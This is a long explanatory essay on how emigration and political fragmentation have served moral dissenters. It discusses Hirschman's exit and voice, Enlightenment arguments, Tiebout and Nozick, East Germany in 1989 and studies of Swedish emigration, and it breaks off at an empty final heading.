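# Political fragmentation and exit as refuge for moral dissenters

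## What leaving can do for a moral minority

Political fragmentation is the division of a region among many independent jurisdictions, each a territory in which one authority makes and enforces the law. Europe around 1500 is the usual example. It had at least 200 independent states, according to the count used in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang 2017), while China was a single polity. The average European state had just over 300,000 inhabitants and covered about 25,000 square kilometres, equal to a square about 160 kilometres on each side, so other rulers were never very far away.

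The ability to leave mattered a good deal to moral dissenters, people who reject a practice or doctrine that most of their society accepts as right. French Protestants, English Quakers and people escaping slavery in the American South crossed borders to get beyond the reach of authorities that would have punished them. Some only wanted to be left alone, while others kept campaigning from abroad or built societies on different principles. Scholars disagree about what these departures did for moral reform, mostly because they differ on what leaving can accomplish.

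### Exit and voice

The standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. In states, churches and communities, voice means arguing, protesting or voting for change.

Suppose a town's public school gets worse. One family moves its child to a private school, while another complains to the school board until somebody does something. Hirschman worried that in such cases the families who care most about quality leave early, so the school loses the parents who would have complained most effectively, while their departure does little by itself to make the school improve.

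For a political case he turned to the seventeenth-century emigrants to America, as the historian Louis Hartz described them. They knew the oppressions of European life well. They could have stayed to fight the church law and feudal law they objected to, as some of their contemporaries did, but they left and set up a different society on another continent. Hartz thought this made them unusual revolutionaries, since they created a new order without having to destroy the old one.

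Brian Barry, reviewing the book in 1974, pointed out that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions. A person can leave and protest publicly, or stay and say nothing, as a great many dissenters surely have. Being able to leave also may not make people more powerful. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that people with few ways out are more likely to organise, because they have to live with whatever the authorities decide.

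### Four uses of exit

The simplest thing exit can do is protect a person. Giuseppe Mazzini (1805–1872), who wrote and conspired for a free and united Italy, spent most of his adult life depending on it. His career appears at some length in Potrafke and Vaubel (2016), in *The Interjurisdictional Migration of European Authors of Liberty, 1660*, a statistical study of writers who argued for a liberal order. After a failed uprising in 1831 and several months in prison, Mazzini fled to Geneva and then to France. Two years later a military tribunal in Piedmont sentenced him to death in his absence, and in 1858 a court in Genoa did so again. Neither got to carry out the sentence. (He also advocated insurrection, so the governments that wanted him had more than his opinions to complain of.)

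Exit can also keep a cause alive until there is an opening at home. After the authorities in Italy closed two newspapers he wrote for, Mazzini founded a society, Young Italy, and a periodical of the same name in Marseille. When revolution broke out in 1848, he travelled to Milan and then helped to govern the short-lived Roman republic. But leaving does not automatically have this effect. Hirschman distinguished émigrés, who keep fighting the old society from outside, from immigrants, who soon "couldn't care less" about it. He put most of those who settled America among the immigrants. Such immigrants are safe, but their leaving does not help the people still living under the practice.

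Third, rulers may behave better because they fear losing people. The French economist and minister Turgot wrote in 1778 that the asylum America offered to the oppressed would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hardly anyone needs to leave for this to work, provided the threat is believable. Dincecco and Wang model this as a game between a ruler who needs money for war and an elite who have it. The ruler can seize the money or bargain for it. The elite can pay, move abroad, or demand something in return, such as a say in government. The demand is more likely to succeed where there are many states nearby than in a large unified empire, because the elite can credibly threaten to move and a ruler with enemies on several sides badly needs them to stay.

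The threat of exit might lead rulers to bargain with rich taxpayers, but how much it helps a moral minority depends on whether the ruler wants its members to stay. A government may fear losing skilled weavers who are heretics but be glad when a penniless preacher leaves. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, thought it obvious that the emigration of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, and noted that many such regimes have deported their opponents to get this benefit sooner. The threat of exit can also hinder reform. When a government plans to tax the privileges of the rich, they can threaten to take their capital abroad, which Hirschman considered a serious obstacle to reform in smaller and poorer countries.

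Finally, people who leave can show that a reform works. Defenders of an established practice usually predict disaster if it ends, and a functioning society without the practice is better evidence against that prediction than argument alone. This is an example of what economists call yardstick competition, in which citizens compare their own government with others and complain when theirs does worse. Potrafke and Vaubel rightly list it separately from exit, because the pressure comes from the people who stayed. But someone has to try the reform first, and a minority that cannot win a vote anywhere may be able to try it only by gathering in one place and becoming the majority there.

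### What a refuge requires

Leaving helps dissenters only if they can reach a refuge, a place where they are safe from the authority they fled. This first requires somewhere with different rules, and the number of states is only a rough guide to whether such a place exists. Dincecco and Wang report an average of nearly 85 sovereign states in Europe from 1000 to 1799, against 1.5 in China, but having many states doesn't help a heretic if they all burn people for the same heresy. The number that matters is how many states differ on the point at issue, and for some practices it has been zero.

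The person also needs the means to leave. In 1748, David Hume questioned whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave his country. He compared calling this a free choice to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. Merchants of the same century could leave much more easily because their wealth was in bills of exchange, which they could send across a border in a letter. Hirschman objected that income and wealth also decide who can take part in modern foot voting, which means choosing the rules one lives under by moving to where they apply. Distance seems to have mattered less, at least for well-known writers. Potrafke and Vaubel used a country's size to estimate how hard it was to leave, and found that authors in small countries were only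 slightly more likely to emigrate.

People who leave also need somewhere that will let them in, which is easy to forget because so much of the theory concerns the state they leave. Mazzini's time in Switzerland shows how insecure permission to stay can be, even in a country with many separate authorities. In 1836 the Swiss confederation ordered him to leave. The citizens of Grenchen, a small town in the canton of Solothurn, had voted to make him an honorary citizen, partly in gratitude for his collecting the region's folk songs, but the cantonal government overruled them. He hid in the country for another six months. On a later visit the confederation tried to expel him again, and this time the authorities in Geneva, Vaud and Ticino protected him. Having several jurisdictions inside one country gave him more places to seek refuge, but it also increased the number of officials who could refuse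 him.

A refuge also has to be safe from pursuit. Mazzini left France for Geneva in 1833 because the government in Turin had pressed the French to get rid of him. Even in London, where he was freer than anywhere else, the home secretary had his private letters opened for a time and passed the contents to the Austrian and Neapolitan governments. After 1849 the Swiss arrested a Piedmontese spy who confessed that he had orders to kidnap Mazzini and take him to Turin. Rendition, the forced return of a fugitive, would have meant his death. He avoided it for four decades through some luck and by moving often.

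### When leaving is worth the risk

Potrafke and Vaubel describe the emigrant's choice as a comparison between the cost of staying, which is repression, and the cost of leaving. For a fugitive the danger of rendition belongs on the second side of the scale. A person leaves when

harm of staying > cost of moving + (chance of return × penalty on return)

In a simple example, staying does a person 100 units of harm, moving is a burden of 30, and a forced return carries a penalty of 200. The units are arbitrary, and only their proportions matter. The penalty must cover everything that follows a forced return, including the original harm. Leaving is worthwhile if 30 plus 200 times the chance of return is less than 100, which means the chance must be below 35 percent. At 30 percent, the expected burden of leaving is 90 and the person goes, while at 40 percent it is 110 and they stay.

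Small changes in the other numbers shift that limit a lot. If the penalty doubles to 400, the person will accept only a 17.5 percent chance of return. If moving costs 100, they stay even when the refuge is perfectly safe, which is the situation of Hume's peasant. Real people are less calculating, and many would refuse a gamble that the arithmetic favors or take one that it doesn't. The calculation still helps show how a government can influence departures. A ruler could lower the limit from 35 to 15 percent either by raising the cost of moving from 30 to 70 or by reducing the harm of staying from 100 to 60. The ruler keeps the same people either way, but only reducing the harm makes the minority's lives better.

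Governments have responded to emigration both by giving people reasons to stay and by preventing them from leaving. Hirschman compared Ireland and East Germany in the 1950s, when each was losing people to a larger neighbour with the same language. Irish emigration reached 15 per thousand inhabitants a year between 1956 and 1961 and became an election issue. In 1958 Ireland adopted an economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Irish emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman left open how much of this was due to the plan and how much to economic troubles in Britain that made it less attractive to emigrants. Most Irish emigrants were looking for work, and a government that will change its economic policy to keep workers may be much less willing to change its moral or religious doctrine to keep dissenters.

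A nearby border may also encourage people to speak out, even if they never cross it. Potrafke and Vaubel suggest that authors were probably more outspoken when they knew they could escape if things went wrong. They did not measure this, and it would be hard to measure.

### Dissenters and victims

Dissenters partly control how much harm they suffer by staying. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong, in a society that punishes people for saying so, can reduce the harm by keeping quiet, though they lose some self-respect and may find the silence unbearable. Keeping quiet does not reduce the harm to an enslaved person at all, because the harm is slavery itself.

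Two groups of people cross borders: dissenters, who flee because of what they believe or say, and victims, who flee a wrong that others are doing to them. Victims need no unusual moral opinions to want to escape. Once abroad, many become witnesses, able to describe the practice to people who have never seen it with more authority than a dissenter who has only argued against it. Victims also tend to start with less money and fewer contacts than dissenters, and somebody at home may have a financial interest in getting them back.

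Potrafke and Vaubel collected 401 well-known authors, of whom 197 emigrated at least once because of political repression. They left out people who emigrated for purely religious reasons, among them Jews, Quakers and Huguenots (the French Protestants). This excludes people who were certainly moral dissenters, such as a Quaker who fled because he refused to swear oaths. They also had too little information to account for racial persecution. At least ten of the 197 were of Jewish origin, so some may have been in danger because of their origin as well as their politics. Famous authors had publishers, correspondents and often a university education, so their experience is weak evidence about runaway slaves, whose chances of getting out, getting in elsewhere and staying free were quite different.

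There are three competing views of how exit affects reform. The oldest, held by thinkers from Hume to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, is that having many competing jurisdictions protects dissenters and helps their reforms spread. The second is that leaving weakens reform at home by removing the people who would have fought for it. Hirschman, who had argued this, qualified his position after the collapse of East Germany. The third is that reform needs a central power strong enough to impose it on places that would otherwise continue to allow the wrong.

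## The case for divided power

The claim that many competing jurisdictions protect dissenters is called the Hume-Montesquieu-Kant hypothesis, after the three philosophers whom Potrafke and Vaubel credit with suggesting it first. In Potrafke and Vaubel's version, freedom rose in Europe because nobody ruled all of it. Gifted people could go elsewhere, so a European prince could not treat them as ruthlessly as a Chinese emperor or an Ottoman sultan could. The three philosophers did link liberty to Europe's divisions, but in the passages later writers usually cite, none of them relies much on dissenters actually leaving.

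### The eighteenth-century arguments

Hume, in *The Rise of Arts and Sciences* (1742), argued that nothing favours learning more than a group of neighbouring independent states linked by trade, because small territories limit both a ruler's power to force people and his authority over them. In a large country, most people never hear of oppression in a distant part, and no province dares to rebel because it doesn't know what the others will do. News of oppression reaches everyone in a small state at once. Hume also quotes the Prince of Condé's remark that no man is a hero to his valet, since a prince has less authority over people who see him up close.

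By authority he meant the influence of a great reputation over people's minds, which he thought as destructive of free thought as any sovereign. Neighbouring nations are jealous of one another and slow to accept each other's opinions on trust. The French embraced Descartes's philosophy, and foreigners found its weak points. Newton's severest critics were also foreigners. China had one law and one language, so the authority of Confucius spread easily throughout the empire, and later generations did not dare to dispute what their ancestors had all accepted.

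This is promising for a moral dissenter, because a practice that everyone at home finds natural may look strange from across a border. It works without anyone moving, as long as books and opinions travel. It fails where the neighbours all defer to the same authority. Hume's example was medieval Europe, which had many princes, but where the Catholic church was "really one large state within itself" and all the schools taught Aristotle. Evidence against Hume would be a region of independent trading states that kept agreeing for centuries without a common authority to enforce agreement.

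Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that geography favoured liberty in Europe and despotism in Asia. Asia's wide plains made for great empires, and he thought only fear could hold an empire together, since a distant governor must not dare to ignore the ruler's orders. In his account, nature divided Europe into states of moderate size, where a ruler could govern by law and had a strong reason to, because a state without law would decay and its neighbours would conquer it. Over time, he thought, this had formed "a genius for liberty". He also claimed that no history of any Asian country contains a single passage showing a free spirit, which nobody would defend now. A lawless state of moderate size that survived for generations among strong neighbours would be evidence against his argument.

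Elsewhere in the same book, Montesquieu made an argument about the exit of money rather than people. Persecuted Jews, he wrote, used the bill of exchange to put their wealth beyond the reach of violence. (He believed they had invented it, which is a legend.) According to Céline Spector, a scholar of Montesquieu, he thought that once merchants could move their wealth out of a king's reach, confiscation became foolish as well as cruel, and a king who wanted a prosperous country had to govern it decently. This assumes that capital can move easily, whether or not people can. In his view, commerce could keep a moderate state from sliding into despotism, but it could not reform an existing despotism. Russia would have liked to give up despotism, he thought, but trade requires the free exchange of money, which contradicted all its laws. Capital flight may therefore have less effect on despots than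 on moderate rulers, even though despots need more restraint.

Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that the ambition of states would lead them to religious freedom. He reasoned that a government that stops people from seeking their own welfare in their own way damages commerce, which weakens the state abroad. Rulers would therefore lift restrictions one by one and eventually allow general religious freedom, out of self-interest rather than kindness. Kant added the condition that rulers must know their own interest. A king who thinks heresy will bring God's anger on his realm would see his interest differently. A persecuting state that stayed rich and strong for a century or two would also be a serious problem for the argument.

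Kant is also an odd thinker to cite in support of permanent division. He thought rivalry between states was healthy in itself, but he expected war and the cost of armaments to exhaust them until they joined a league with a united power to enforce its law. His one worry about such a league was that humanity's vitality might "fall asleep".

The argument that people will leave is much plainer in Turgot. His prediction about America's asylum comes from a letter to the preacher Richard Price in London, written almost two years after the king dismissed him as finance minister. European rulers would have to become just, he reasoned, because their subjects could now escape so easily from bad government. "Easily" is doing a lot of work here, given the price of an Atlantic crossing. He was not starry-eyed about the refuge. He objected to state constitutions that demanded religious oaths, and he called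 slavery in the southern colonies incompatible with a good constitution. Nor did he admire division for its own sake. He complained that the American union was too loose and feared it would become a copy of Europe, with separate powers fighting over territory and trade. What he valued was one more place to go. If European governments had lost large numbers of subjects to America and grown no more just, or had simply locked the ports, he would have been wrong. (He asked Price not to answer in detail by post, because officials would open the letter.)

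### Mokyr's mechanism

In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) turned these remarks into a step-by-step account of how dissenting thinkers escaped control. He wants to explain economic growth, so he writes mostly about dissenters who challenged accepted views of nature rather than accepted morals, although the same authorities often punished both kinds of dissent.

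He quotes Edward Gibbon, who observed that the victim of a modern tyrant could easily find "a secure refuge" abroad and complain freely from there. Rome's enemies had nowhere to flee because its empire filled the known world.

Mokyr's account begins with the audience European scholars had in what they called the Republic of Letters, a community that corresponded and argued across borders. An original book takes the same effort to write however many people read it, so a larger readership made the effort more worthwhile. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr compares this with what the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt in 1769, that it was not worth making Watt's steam engine for three counties but well worth it for all the world. A writer with readers in many countries could also survive his own prince's disapproval.

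The authorities also could not act together. To suppress an idea, they had to agree on which orthodoxy to defend and all enforce it, which nobody could organise after the Reformation. Even the Catholic side quarrelled. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the leading Catholic power, and denounced the cardinal leading the Catholic restoration in England as a heretic. Mokyr does not think any one European society was unusually tolerant. The Protestant reformer Melanchthon, himself a rebel, wanted "wise rulers" to restrain men like Copernicus. No one controlled the whole continent, though many people would have used such control to silence their opponents.

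Thinkers took advantage of this by moving. Hobbes and Grotius took refuge in Paris, and Descartes lived in the Netherlands for many years. When the Sorbonne condemned a book by the philosopher Helvétius in 1758, he went to England and later to Potsdam, and by 1765 he was back in France and in favour. Voltaire bought an estate at Ferney, inside France but close enough to the border for a quick escape, and beyond the reach of Geneva's rules against private theatres. Publishers also made use of borders. Galileo's *Discorsi* was published in Leiden in 1638, and Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

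Finally, rulers competed to host people whom other rulers had driven out or failed to keep. A famous scholar could advise a king, serve as his diplomat, and bring prestige to his court. So the expected reward for a new idea rose and the expected punishment fell. Mokyr thinks that by the eighteenth century many authorities had more or less given up on serious suppression.

This argument depends on dissenters being able to move, however unpleasant moving was. Scholars who knew Latin and had correspondents in other countries usually could. A weaver with heretical opinions had neither advantage, and no prince wanted him at court. Mokyr also grants that fleeing intolerance was not the main reason scholars moved, since many were looking for teachers or a living. If anything, this seems to help his case, because someone whose career already spans several countries can more easily flee one of them.

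One objection is that India, the Middle East and Africa were politically fragmented for long periods without the same result. In the VoxEU column, Mokyr answers that fragmentation must be combined with intellectual unity. If every small state is also a separate intellectual world, a dissenter who leaves loses his readers. The answer is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can explain away a stagnant fragmented region by deciding afterwards that it lacked unity. Better evidence against Mokyr would be a finding that thinkers condemned in one country were usually condemned in the next. Potrafke and Vaubel say they would reject the whole hypothesis if repression did not drive authors to emigrate. They and others have since tested parts of it on European data.

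Fragmentation also did harm, which its defenders mostly admit. The French and German wars of religion were destructive and failed to suppress heresy. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) lists freedom of movement among four conditions for innovation, but he calls fragmentation "a knife-edge problem" and gives the outbreak of war in August 1914 as an example of how it can end.

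### Pressure without departures

Rulers may relax their control even when nobody can leave. One reason is yardstick competition, in which people judge their own country by comparing it with others. Hume gives a moral example, saying that the English became ashamed of their indecent plays by looking at French ones. People who cannot leave can still make such comparisons if news gets in, so the difficulty of moving hardly matters. It would count against this mechanism if well-informed citizens envied their neighbours for decades and their rulers conceded nothing.

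Another argument, summarised by Potrafke and Vaubel, is that rulers with military rivals had to grant liberties to raise the morale of their troops. If so, the people who benefit are those the ruler needs in his army, and pacifists would gain little. Hume thought war could have the opposite effect. In a footnote on China, he argued that its monarchy was not truly absolute because the country had so few dangerous neighbours. It had let its army decay into a poor militia that could not put down a general revolt, so the emperor had to restrain his governors by law. On that view, building up an army against foreign rivals also strengthens a ruler against his subjects.

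These mechanisms are easy to confuse because European states supplied all of them at once. A government that closes its border removes exit but leaves the others in place, since foreign news still arrives and foreign armies still threaten. If exit was what restrained the ruler, repression should then get worse.

### Towns that compete for residents

Twentieth-century writers applied the idea from European history to the question of how a society ought to be organised. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout argued that a government can't learn how much people value a park by asking them, because anyone who expects to be taxed according to their answer has a reason to understate the park's value to them. His solution was to let people choose among many towns with different services and taxes, so that they reveal what they want by where they move.

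His assumptions are strict, and he knew it:

- People can move freely, and they do move to the town that suits them best.
- They know how the towns differ, and there are many towns.
- Jobs do not tie anyone down. (Tiebout supposes that everyone lives on dividends.)
- One town's services neither help nor harm people in another.
- Each town has a size at which its services cost least per resident, and towns below that size try to attract newcomers.

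Tiebout was thinking about beaches and schools, but the sorting in his model can also give a moral minority a local majority. Suppose ten towns have 100 voters each, and ten voters in every town want a reform that the rest oppose. The reformers lose everywhere. If 41 reformers from the other towns swap homes with 41 opponents in one town, the reformers have 51 votes there and can pass the reform without anyone changing their mind.

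The model assumes that moving is free. Tiebout accepted that in practice it is not, and concluded that governments should make moving easier. The model would fail if people who disliked their town's policies stayed anyway because of work or family, or if towns that lost residents made no effort to win them back. For moral questions, its weakest assumption is the one about harm. A town that permits a cruel practice may suit everyone who chose to live there and still be terrible for victims who had no choice.

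### Communities one may leave

Robert Nozick's version, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rests on the fact that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them. He asks the reader to imagine a world and fill it with people, each of whom can leave for a world of their own imagining. If you imagine a world in which everyone serves you, everyone else will soon leave. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

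The real-world counterpart is Nozick's framework, in which people can found, join and leave communities. A community may have rules that Nozick would never allow a state to impose, and may even abolish private property among its members, because they agreed to join and can leave. Communities that work badly lose members, and others copy the ones that work well. But the framework depends on a central authority with the limited duties of stopping communities from attacking one another and protecting each person's right to leave.

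In the thought experiment, people can move without difficulty. Nozick recognised that in reality even finding out about other communities is hard, that some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and that children need a way to learn what else exists. If harsh communities keep their members mainly because those members have never heard of anything better, their staying is poor evidence that they consent.

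Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where each island is a community under its own authority. Its members may live by rules that liberals find oppressive, as long as nobody prevents them from leaving. Above all, Kukathas wants to protect people from having to act against their conscience. People disagree deeply about what justice requires, and a power strong enough to correct every island's mistakes could also impose its own on all of them. A moral dissenter who is in the minority nearly everywhere has good reason to find this arrangement attractive.

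Unlike Tiebout, Kukathas does not need moving to be easy. He holds that a person can be free to leave even when leaving means giving up a great deal, as an executive is free to resign from a job that pays millions. He requires that the community not hold its members by force and that a wider society be willing to take them in. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it allows that people may lose their family and livelihood when they leave. Critics such as Susan Moller Okin reply that a freedom this hard to use is worth little to the people who most need it. On Kukathas's own terms, the theory would be undermined by evidence that communities hold members by force when no one outside has the authority to stop them, or that nobody will admit those who leave.

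### Decisive choices

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes the most general case for foot voting in *Free to Move* (2020). His argument starts from voter ignorance. One ballot in an American presidential election has on average about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, so most voters sensibly don't bother to study the candidates carefully. People choosing where to live do have a reason to research their options, because they get what they choose.

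Suppose that living under the better of two policies is worth $20,000 to someone, and that an evening's research raises their chance of picking it by ten percentage points. If they are deciding where to move, the research is worth $2,000. If they are deciding how to vote, and their vote has a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, it is worth about three thousandths of a cent. Somin's favourite illustration is the movement of Black southerners to the North in the early twentieth century. Many had little schooling and most could not vote, but they learned enough about conditions in other states to make a choice that greatly improved their lives.

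Somin admits that moving can be expensive. He would reduce the cost by handing more decisions to small units such as cities and private communities, where a move may be only a few miles, and by opening national borders to far more migrants. He fears a world government because nobody could leave it. Evidence that movers know as little about the laws of their destination as voters know about their candidates would weaken his case, and people often move for a job or a cheaper house. Somin can reply that jobs and house prices partly reflect good or bad policy, so these movers respond to policy without studying it. This reply is fair for economic policy but much less convincing for moral questions, because a prosperous place may still permit something dreadful.

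The arithmetic also changes for a voter who cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $20,000 to each of 300 million citizens, the same evening's research before an election has an expected value of $10,000 when everyone's benefit is counted, five times what it is worth to the person who is moving. Few voters seem to reason this way, since surveys find most of them badly informed. Moral dissenters are more likely than most to do so, because someone who votes against slavery is usually voting on behalf of others. If that voter moves to a state without slavery, the move changes only which laws the voter lives under, and the people enslaved in the old state have one fewer ally at the next election.

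## The case for staying: does emigration weaken reform at home?

How much emigration weakens a reform depends on which supporters leave. If Hirschman was right that the people who care most tend to leave first, as with the parents at the failing school, a church or a country can lose most of its critics even if only a small share of its members leave.

One person's emigration can stop a protest from spreading, depending on who leaves. Suppose ten villagers object to the same practice. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on up to the most timid, who needs nine companions. If all ten stay, all ten end up protesting. If the villager who needs one companion emigrates, the boldest protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. The other eight still object to the practice but don't protest. If the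 most timid villager emigrates instead, the remaining nine all protest.

The case for staying assumes that protest has some chance of success. Hirschman himself left Berlin in 1933, and the editor's introduction to *The Essential Hirschman*, a collection of his essays, describes his guilt about it. But it is hard to see what he could have achieved by staying. The Nazi government did not listen to young Jewish socialists, and it later murdered most of the German Jews who remained within its reach.

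### Emigration as a safety valve

In 1978 Hirschman applied the argument to the great emigration from Europe before the First World War. States that had long forbidden their subjects to leave now let them go. He thought they did so because emigration slowed population growth and the crowding of cities, without ever seeming to take enough workers to hamper industry. It also removed malcontents. The ships to America, he wrote, carried many "actual or potential anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries". Since new immigrants tend to keep quiet at first, he thought total protest fell on both sides of the Atlantic.

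His one piece of statistical evidence was a study of Italy in the decade before the war, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. This fits the theory, but the same pattern could have appeared even if emigration had no effect on politics. Whether a region had small farms or large estates might have influenced both its emigration and its support for socialism.

In the same decades, however, many of the countries losing people extended the right to vote. Hirschman suggested that emigration had helped make this possible, because with so many of the militants gone, rulers could let the remaining population into politics at less risk. He wondered whether the emigration of Greek, Portuguese and Spanish workers in the 1960s and early 1970s had also made those countries' moves to democracy easier. If he was right, emigration weakens radical protest but makes moderate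 reform easier. That is mixed news for moral dissenters, whose demands are usually among those a nervous ruler would be relieved to be rid of. This is only a conjecture, however, and Hirschman looked for historians who had considered the connection but found none.

The habit of leaving can also keep voice from developing at all. In 1944 the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how, among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families left to join another band if they found their chief too demanding or too poor at finding food. Hirschman thought such a habit sustains itself, because people who can always settle a dispute by walking away have little need for ways to argue it out.

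### The people who cannot leave

The political philosopher Okin argued against Kukathas that exit helps only those who are able to leave. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she applied this argument to minority religious and cultural groups within liberal states, where the people who most need to leave are often girls and women.

A brother and sister who grow up in the same house can have the same legal right to leave their group but very different chances of using it. Her parents may take her out of school early, choose a husband for her while she is still very young, and teach her from infancy that a good woman obeys. By the time she might want to leave, she may have no money of her own, no qualifications, and hardly any acquaintances outside the group. She may not even be able to imagine another life. Her brother may have a trade and be able to leave next week.

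Okin also thought that people who find it hard to leave have less influence inside the group, because nobody has to worry about losing them. Many women do not want to leave because they are attached to their religion and relatives, and they would like fair treatment where they are. Telling them that they may go makes the victims of the injustice bear its burden. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh disagreed with much of her view of minority cultures. According to his *Varied Moral World*, even requiring groups to respect basic liberties and sexual equality would not satisfy her, because she thinks many practices that keep women subordinate are too subtle for the law to catch.

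Schooling and money would make it easier for women to use their right to leave. But they would also help the most determined women leave first, which is what Hirschman worried about. The women who stayed would benefit only if the group cared about losing those who left.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of its history, East Germany seemed to confirm Hirschman's original theory. People who hated the government tried to get to West Germany, where they could claim citizenship. After 1961 the Wall stopped most of them, but the authorities let some troublesome critics leave and expelled others, so the opposition kept losing its leaders. Poles had no equivalent of West Germany to move to, and they built a much stronger opposition.

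In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans crossed it. Others climbed the fence of the West German embassy in Prague. Protest in East Germany grew during this exodus, though it should have shrunk if emigration only reduced discontent. On 25 September people in Leipzig began to march every Monday. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays, the largest on 6 November with more than 300,000 people. The Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

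Hirschman (1993) revised his earlier view of these events, concluding that flight and protest had brought down the regime together. East Germans had once left singly and in secret, but now they left in crowds, on West German television, which most of the country could watch. Viewers could see how many others were unhappy and how little the police could do about it. The departures also shook people who had no wish to go. When some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted that they wanted out, others began to shout back that they were staying. In the village of ten objectors, it was as if the second villager had left so noisily that all the others needed fewer companions than before.

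Mass emigration may itself be a form of protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that it is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under an authoritarian government.

The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the connection in 2003 by comparing emigration and protest across East German counties. Protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. A shortage of people can hardly explain the fall, since only about 2 percent of East Germans left during 1989. Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) that the flight gave the discontented something to rally around, but heavy losses broke up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organise. The comparison cannot rule out that the counties with the most emigration differed in other ways. Still, both the rise and the fall have a plausible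 explanation, which suggests that Hirschman's two theories may each hold at a different level of emigration.

East Germany was also an extreme case. The communist leaders of Poland and Hungary could bargain over reform and expect their countries to survive it. East Germany's leaders ruled the smaller part of a divided nation, next to a richer and freer part, so an open border threatened the state's existence. Hardly any moral minority can frighten a government that much by leaving. Many of the early protesters also didn't get what they had asked for, because they had wanted a reformed East Germany and not a merger with the West.

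### Frost and the Swedish labour movement

Sweden provides a slower test with much better data. About 1.3 million people, equal to a quarter of the country's average population over the period, left between 1860 and 1920, mostly for the United States. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) asked whether the places that lost more people became more or less politically active afterwards.

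A harsh employer might both drive workers abroad and crush the local union, so simply comparing those places with others could make emigration seem to weaken unions when the employer was to blame. The two economists therefore needed a cause of emigration unrelated to politics, and they used the weather. Frosts in the growing season ruined harvests in much of Sweden between 1864 and 1867, and the first wave of mass emigration followed. The economists counted a frost shock for each growing-season month in which the number of freezing nights was more than one standard deviation above the local average. The median municipality had three such shocks in the four years.

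A bad frost led more people to emigrate where a port was close, and more than 95 percent of emigrants left through Gothenburg or Malmö. Frost might also affect politics directly by making people poor, and living near a port might affect it through trade. Karadja and Prawitz therefore controlled for both and used only the extra emigration that came from the combination of frost and a nearby port.

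As an invented example, suppose that frost raised emigration by 10 percentage points in districts near a port and by 4 points in remote ones, and that it raised later union membership by 3 points near a port and by 1 point in remote districts. The extra 6 points of emigration near ports then go with an extra 2 points of union membership, so each point of emigration seems to have added a third of a point to membership. This inference holds only if frost had no other reason to affect union membership differently near ports.

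The frosts mattered for decades because emigrants sent for their relatives. Up to half of all travellers went on prepaid tickets from America. In the working-paper version of the study, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) estimated these effects:

- Doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party by about 2.3 percentage points between 1900 and 1920. That would lift an average municipality to the 90th percentile.
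- Ten percent more emigration raised participation in the general strike of 1909 by 0.32 percentage points.
- Ten percent more emigration also raised turnout in the national elections of 1911 to 1921 by about 0.8 points and the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points.

Doubling emigration also raised local welfare spending per head in 1919 by about 40 percent of the average. In 1918, when rich residents could cast up to 40 votes each in local elections, spending was already higher in places with more emigration, so the rich may have been making concessions before democracy forced them to.

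Karadja and Prawitz think a likely reason is that workers with relatives in America could take more risks. Employers routinely sacked, evicted and blacklisted union members, which was less frightening to workers who could emigrate. Unions understood this, and in Stockholm they ran English classes for members who wanted to go. American ideas seem to have mattered less, since free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American links, did not grow faster where emigration was high.

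The Swedish town of Ljusne is an example of the threat of emigration in use. The main employer, Count Walther von Hallwyl, owned every building in town and forbade his workers to organise. In 1906 the local Social Democrats sent an angry telegram to the king, and the company fired the leading members and had the police threaten others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated rather than give in. Newspapers across Sweden reported it, and the count's reputation suffered badly. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers. The case supports the theory, but awkwardly, because the people who had stood up to the count were by then in America.

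The Swedish results are in dispute. Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the study, objected that about 30 percent of all Swedish emigrants are missing from the data, which could distort the estimates. His revised comment (2022), under the same title, adds that the study fails to control for migration within Sweden and has problems with its statistical inference. Inference is difficult because the temperatures for about 2,400 municipalities came from only 32 weather stations, an average of 75 municipalities per station. There were therefore far fewer independent frosts than municipalities, and ignoring this makes the result look more certain than it is.

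In their reply, Karadja and Prawitz (2020) reported two tests in which the missing emigrants did not bias the findings. They also argued that Pettersson-Lidbom's extra controls remove most of the variation in frost that the method relies on. The study's findings are probably less certain than its precise figures suggest. But this doubt does little to support the case for staying, because Pettersson-Lidbom argues that the link between emigration and politics disappears under better methods, not that emigration weakened the labour movement.

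### Mexico, El Salvador and comparisons between countries

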